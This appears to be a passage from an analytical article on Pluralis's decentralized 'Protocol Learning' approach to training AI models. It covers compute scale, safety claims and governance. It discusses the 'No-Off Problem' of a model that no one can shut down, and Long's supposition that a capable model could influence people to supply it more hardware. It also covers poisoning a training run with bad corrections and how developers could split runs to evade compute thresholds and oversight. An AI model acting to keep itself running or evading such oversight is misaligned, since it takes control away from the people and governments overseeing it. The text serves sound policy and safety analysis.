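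Electricity use is a poor basis for comparing mining with training. Mining chips cannot train a model, so contributors would need different hardware. Mining is also much easier to divide up, because each miner guesses independently, while machines training a model together have to keep exchanging data. Anyone can check a winning guess almost instantly, but Pluralis cannot yet check the work done by the machines in a training network.

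AI hardware also costs far more per watt than Bitcoin mining hardware. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's mining infrastructure at about $30 billion, enough to build one AI site of roughly a gigawatt. Microsoft, Google and others are already building sites of that size. So a network that attracted as much investment as Bitcoin could compete with a large company's data centre, but it would not be 70 times bigger.

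Meta's 2024 purchases are also an outdated measure of the competition. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, about 45 times as many as Meta had planned to own. Anthropic's site in New Carlisle alone had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Long points out that data-centre owners could join a network too. But if ownership follows contribution, they would own much of the model.

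### How far is the frontier?

Slow connections may matter less as models grow. If a model uses twice as many numbers for each token, each stage sends twice as much data but does about four times as much calculation, so it has more time to send each result. The compression may also improve. A test model with about 1 billion weights needed 40 shared directions, and Pluralis-8B needed only 51 despite using two and a half times as many numbers per token. Avraham and colleagues caution that two models are not enough to establish a scaling law.

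Adding more machines is difficult. The last stage of Pluralis-8B was the slowest, but Pluralis chose not to add machines there because more copies of the stage would have been more likely to drift apart. A network of thousands of machines would probably have to split its model into many more stages, and each extra stage adds delay.

Epoch AI concludes that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably technically feasible, and that assembling enough chips is the bigger problem. The largest decentralized runs grew about 20-fold a year from 2020, compared with about fivefold for recent frontier runs. If both rates continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But judging by Folding@home and Bitcoin, Epoch AI thinks the networks could grow only 30 to 3,000 times larger, and does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

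Training Pluralis-8B took 3.08 × 10²² operations. Covenant-72B took roughly 15 times as many, but every contributor to that run held the full weights. Epoch AI's figures imply about 6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is around 20,000 times as many as Pluralis-8B, and would take more than 2,000 years at the average speed of the Pluralis-8B run. The gap between Pluralis-8B and the largest models of late 2026 is probably wider, since frontier runs were still growing when Epoch AI made its estimate.

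## Would such a model be safer, or harder to stop?

In the December 2024 position paper, Long argues that Protocol Learning would make frontier AI less dangerous overall. Power would be less concentrated, companies and states would have less reason to race, public training recipes would expose tampering, and sealed weights would stop individuals from removing a model's safeguards. But Long also describes a new danger that nobody could switch such a model off, and calls it the approach's most significant long-term risk.

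### Power and racing

Long's main example of concentrated power is an AI tutor. If most children learn from tutors built on a few models, the companies behind those models will shape how a generation sees the world, without having to publish how they trained the models. Long also worries about smaller countries, which cannot afford to build a frontier model and would have to use one that foreign companies design and foreign governments regulate. With Protocol Learning, their governments and citizens could lend hardware to a shared model and get a say in its design.

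Long does not set out any voting rules, but concedes that contributors with more computing power would have more influence. Suppose votes are allocated in proportion to the computing work each contributor does. If 50,000 people each lend a home graphics card, and one company lends 20,000 data-centre chips that are each five times as fast, the company would do two-thirds of the work and could outvote everyone else. Pluralis may have supplied more than half of the computing power for Pluralis-8B, which would have given it a majority of the votes. Giving each contributor one vote wouldn't solve this, since a company could sign up under thousands of names. Small contributors would still have more say than the customers of a closed model, but perhaps not enough to change anything.

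Long expects racing between companies to fade once it becomes clear that pooling hardware produces better models. That requires a network bigger than any company's, which Epoch AI does not expect this decade. Until then, the network would be one more competitor. Companies can also copy its methods, and Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, expect the biggest cloud companies to adopt any useful technique from decentralized training and stay ahead.

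If a network outgrew every company, it would be running the most capable model in the world. So the argument about racing works only when being unable to switch the model off matters most.

Long also thinks guaranteed access to a strong shared model would ease competition between states. That may be true when governments want a model for schools and public services, but a government looking for a military advantage wants one its rivals don't have.

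### Tampering and safeguards

Long claims that a public recipe removes the "entire risk category" of models with hidden dangerous behaviour. Public data and code do make it harder for a designer to plant something secretly. But the model's many contributors calculate corrections to the weights on their own machines, so they could tamper with the model without changing the recipe. Long acknowledges this risk elsewhere in the paper. One defence in Long's survey tolerates up to about 9% malicious participants, but Long notes that such methods do not carry over to models split across machines.

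The claim about safeguards is stronger. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests, then share the result. Sealed weights prevent this as long as they stay sealed. Closed models have the same advantage.

A network could lose this protection by offering too much customization. Long mentions Petals, a project that runs models across volunteers' machines and lets users train and share small add-ons that change a model's behavior without changing its weights. If a Protocol Learning network allowed this, users could remove safeguards without seeing the weights, unless someone checked the add-ons.

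The owners would also have to want safeguards. Long points out that many participants would have to agree before anyone could adapt the model for a harmful purpose, but those participants earn money when people use it. Suppose dropping a safeguard would bring in an extra $10 million a year from customers who want to use the model for fraud. Someone who owned 1% of the model would gain $100,000 a year, and most of the victims would be strangers to them.

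A company faces the same temptation, but a court can fine it, and it has a reputation to lose. Thousands of owners in dozens of countries are much harder to hold responsible, and the majority could outvote those who object. Long says that changes must meet "agreed-upon standards" of safety, but doesn't say who would set them or who could ban an abusive user.

### The No-Off Problem

A few people can shut down a model in a data centre by cutting the power. A Protocol Learning model would keep running as long as enough contributors stayed online to hold all its parts. Long calls this the No-Off Problem.

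A network of 200 machines could run 20 stages, with 10 machines each holding a copy of the same stage. If each machine had a 50% chance of leaving, there would be about a 98% chance that every stage kept at least one machine. If each had a 90% chance of leaving, the network would almost certainly lose a stage, but it could recover if someone had saved a copy.

Long writes that stopping the model would require all participants to withdraw their hardware within a short time. This is an overstatement, because the model needs every stage. The operators of the ten machines holding one stage could stop it by withdrawing together and deleting their copies. But a government trying to arrange this would first have to find out which machines held which stage. Pluralis's method for sealing the weights assumes that the network keeps those assignments secret, so the protection against theft would also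 make the model harder to stop.

Contributors would have a financial reason to stay, and newcomers would have a reason to join. If the network paid its hosts from a fixed pool, each departure would raise the pay of those who remained. Long adds that a sufficiently capable model could influence people to bring in more hardware, even without being self-aware.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model either. But Kryś and colleagues argue that governments still have some control over open-weight models, because running one at scale takes specialized chips, which are mostly in data centres. A network of small machines could remove that control. On the other hand, if a Protocol Learning network collapsed, there might be no complete copy of the model left, whereas copies of a published model would survive on many people's disks.

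The 2026 runs did not have this problem. Only Pluralis ran the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B, on 24 machines, so it could have stopped the run by switching them off. It could presumably have disrupted Pluralis-13B too, since the machines in that run relied on Pluralis's central record-keeping service.

However, Avraham and colleagues want to remove this control and build a protocol that can "function with no central orchestration". They have published Agora's code, and they explain that the programs that do the training can work without the services Pluralis manages. Someone else could therefore start a run that Pluralis could not stop.

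Long does not try to measure the No-Off Problem against the four expected benefits, so the conclusion that overall risk would fall is a judgement. It depends heavily on how likely one thinks it is that people will ever need to shut down a frontier model quickly.

### Could outsiders wreck a dangerous run?

Long suggests that, in an emergency, outsiders could ruin the model by repeatedly joining the network and submitting bad corrections. This could work if the network checks only a sample of the work and confiscates the deposits of those it catches. With a $50 deposit and checks on one piece of work in 50, each bad piece would cost them about $1 on average in lost deposits, so a government could afford to submit millions.

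A competitor that wanted to ruin an honest run could do the same. Low-overhead, nearly perfect compute verification would prevent both attacks, so it would protect dangerous runs as well as honest ones. Long thinks the only way left to stop a dangerous run might then be physical, such as disrupting communication lines.

This emergency measure is also weaker than it sounds because it mainly works during training. Bad corrections cannot damage a model that is no longer learning. Attackers could join as hosts and return junk results, which might make the model's answers useless for a while but would not change its weights. Even during training, contributors could go back to a copy saved before the attack.

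Pluralis needs better verification before it can safely pay contributors. Each improvement would also make this kind of intervention harder, so the company would first need to find another way to stop a dangerous run.

### How would governments oversee it?

Many proposals for overseeing AI assume that large training runs are few and easy to find. Ansari (2026) explains the reasoning in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: large runs need sites that use a lot of power, governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips, and the number of calculations gives a rough measure of what a model can do. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers developers who use more than 10²⁶. Training Pluralis-8B took less than a three-hundredth of the EU threshold.

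Long does not deny the conflict. In the abstract of the workshop version, *Position Paper* (2024), Long writes that decentralization "circumvents centralized governance efforts".

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several distant sites, from decentralized training, in which a community contributes the hardware and no central body coordinates it. Both could help a developer split a run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a small job. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1 synchronized once every 38 minutes, and a developer could vary the interval between synchronizations to disguise the pattern.

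They recommend that cloud providers check customers' identities, monitor workloads and share information with each other. Export controls could also focus more on chip memory and the networking equipment inside machines. They take no position on whether decentralizing AI is good overall, but they argue that it could spread power and allow training on private data that never leaves its owner.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates the cost of evading the rules. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict international limits on AI. The paper simulates a wealthy developer secretly training a model across many small sites, each with an ordinary 100-megabit connection and at most the computing power of 16 H100s. The developer would need 34 sites and $31 million of hardware to exceed the EU threshold,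 and 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion of hardware to exceed California's. In the California case, the model would be only as good as one that an efficient data centre could train with about a fifth of the computation.

The higher estimate is very uncertain. Rahman based the efficiency figures on experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. But many companies could afford the lower cost even if the estimate were far too low. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly argues that if splitting 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres cost 30% more, a state that wanted to break a treaty could easily pay.

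Rahman recommends keeping a registry of chip locations, rewarding whistleblowers, carrying out inspections at short notice, and requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of AI-chip memory. Rahman rejects limiting internet speeds and monitoring internet traffic, because a determined developer could get around both measures.

These remedies suit a secret project better than they suit Protocol Learning, which has to recruit contributors in public. A regulator could find Pluralis's runs on its website, and whistleblowers would have little to reveal. Registration would miss a home computer with one graphics card, which falls far below the limit. Regulators would find it harder to decide whom to order to stop. Rahman notes that some training methods tolerate the loss of whole sites, so inspectors would have to act against many sites at once.

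Checks by cloud providers look more promising, at least for now, since some of the machines in Pluralis's runs came from cloud companies and rental marketplaces. A government could order those companies to withdraw their hardware. Such an order would be less effective if more contributors used their own machines.

### How long will decentralized training lag behind?

The usual reply to these worries is that decentralized training is too small to matter. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz made a version of this argument in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, pointing out that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier training, even if they spread it over several sites. That is a good answer to worries about big companies using several data centres, the article's main subject, but it is less reassuring about a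 network that aims to combine hardware from thousands of other owners.

Epoch AI acknowledges that many proposals for regulating AI depend on this lag. It expects the lag to last through this decade.

Decentralized runs could pass the legal thresholds much sooner, because the thresholds don't rise automatically with the frontier. Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train. If the largest decentralized runs grew 20-fold a year from that level, they would pass the EU threshold around March 2027 and California's around the end of that year. Epoch AI calculates that a network matching Folding@home at its peak could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is above the EU threshold.

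A model can also be dangerous without being the best in the world. Rahman uses an estimate that, as training methods improve, the computing needed to get the same result falls by two-thirds each year. A network could therefore stay years behind the frontier and still reach abilities that worry governments today.

Kryś and colleagues suggest asking how much risk a decentralized model adds beyond what people can already do. Pluralis-8B adds practically none, because anyone can already download far more capable models from companies such as Moonshot. That could change if companies stop publishing their best weights, as Long expects them to.

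Some remedies would also take years to prepare. Ansari cites estimates that building operation counters into chips would take 18 months to four years, and that getting those chips into wide use would take another four. The total is five and a half to eight years, so governments that waited for decentralized training to catch up would be too late to use this method.

### What have outsiders said?

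Independent criticism of Long's safety argument is hard to find. Kryś and colleagues cite the position paper as evidence that people in decentralized AI recognize the No-Off Problem but have no clear solution. They do not examine Long's four claims. Epoch AI discusses Pluralis's engineering, but not its case for lower risk.

Policy writers have mostly discussed decentralized training in general. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published soon after OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, treats it as another reason to doubt that compute thresholds will work. In his newsletter Import AI (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls distributed training one of the most significant "political technologies" in AI research. He argues that better methods would make it less likely that a few owners of huge data centres define the frontier.

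Clark has an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic would compete with such networks. The developers of a rival decentralized system have the opposite interest, but they also expect large effects on policy. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) says that a decentralized protocol "attacks this bottleneck directly", where the bottleneck is the concentration of computing power that makes oversight possible.

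Pluralis's investors have praised its approach, but they stand to profit from its success. Supporters of open-weight models seem to have published little about the approach, even though sealed weights would take away the freedom to run and alter a model privately.

Podcast interviewers have been friendly. The Index Podcast recorded *AI Governance and Decentralized Training with Alexander Joseph Long* (2024) before the position paper came out. Its host, Alex Kehaya, compared a single company's power over AI to "owning a nuke", and mostly asked Long whether the technology would work and how Pluralis would bring it to market. Into the Bytecode's interview lasted well over an hour, with a segment of about six minutes on "research and risks".
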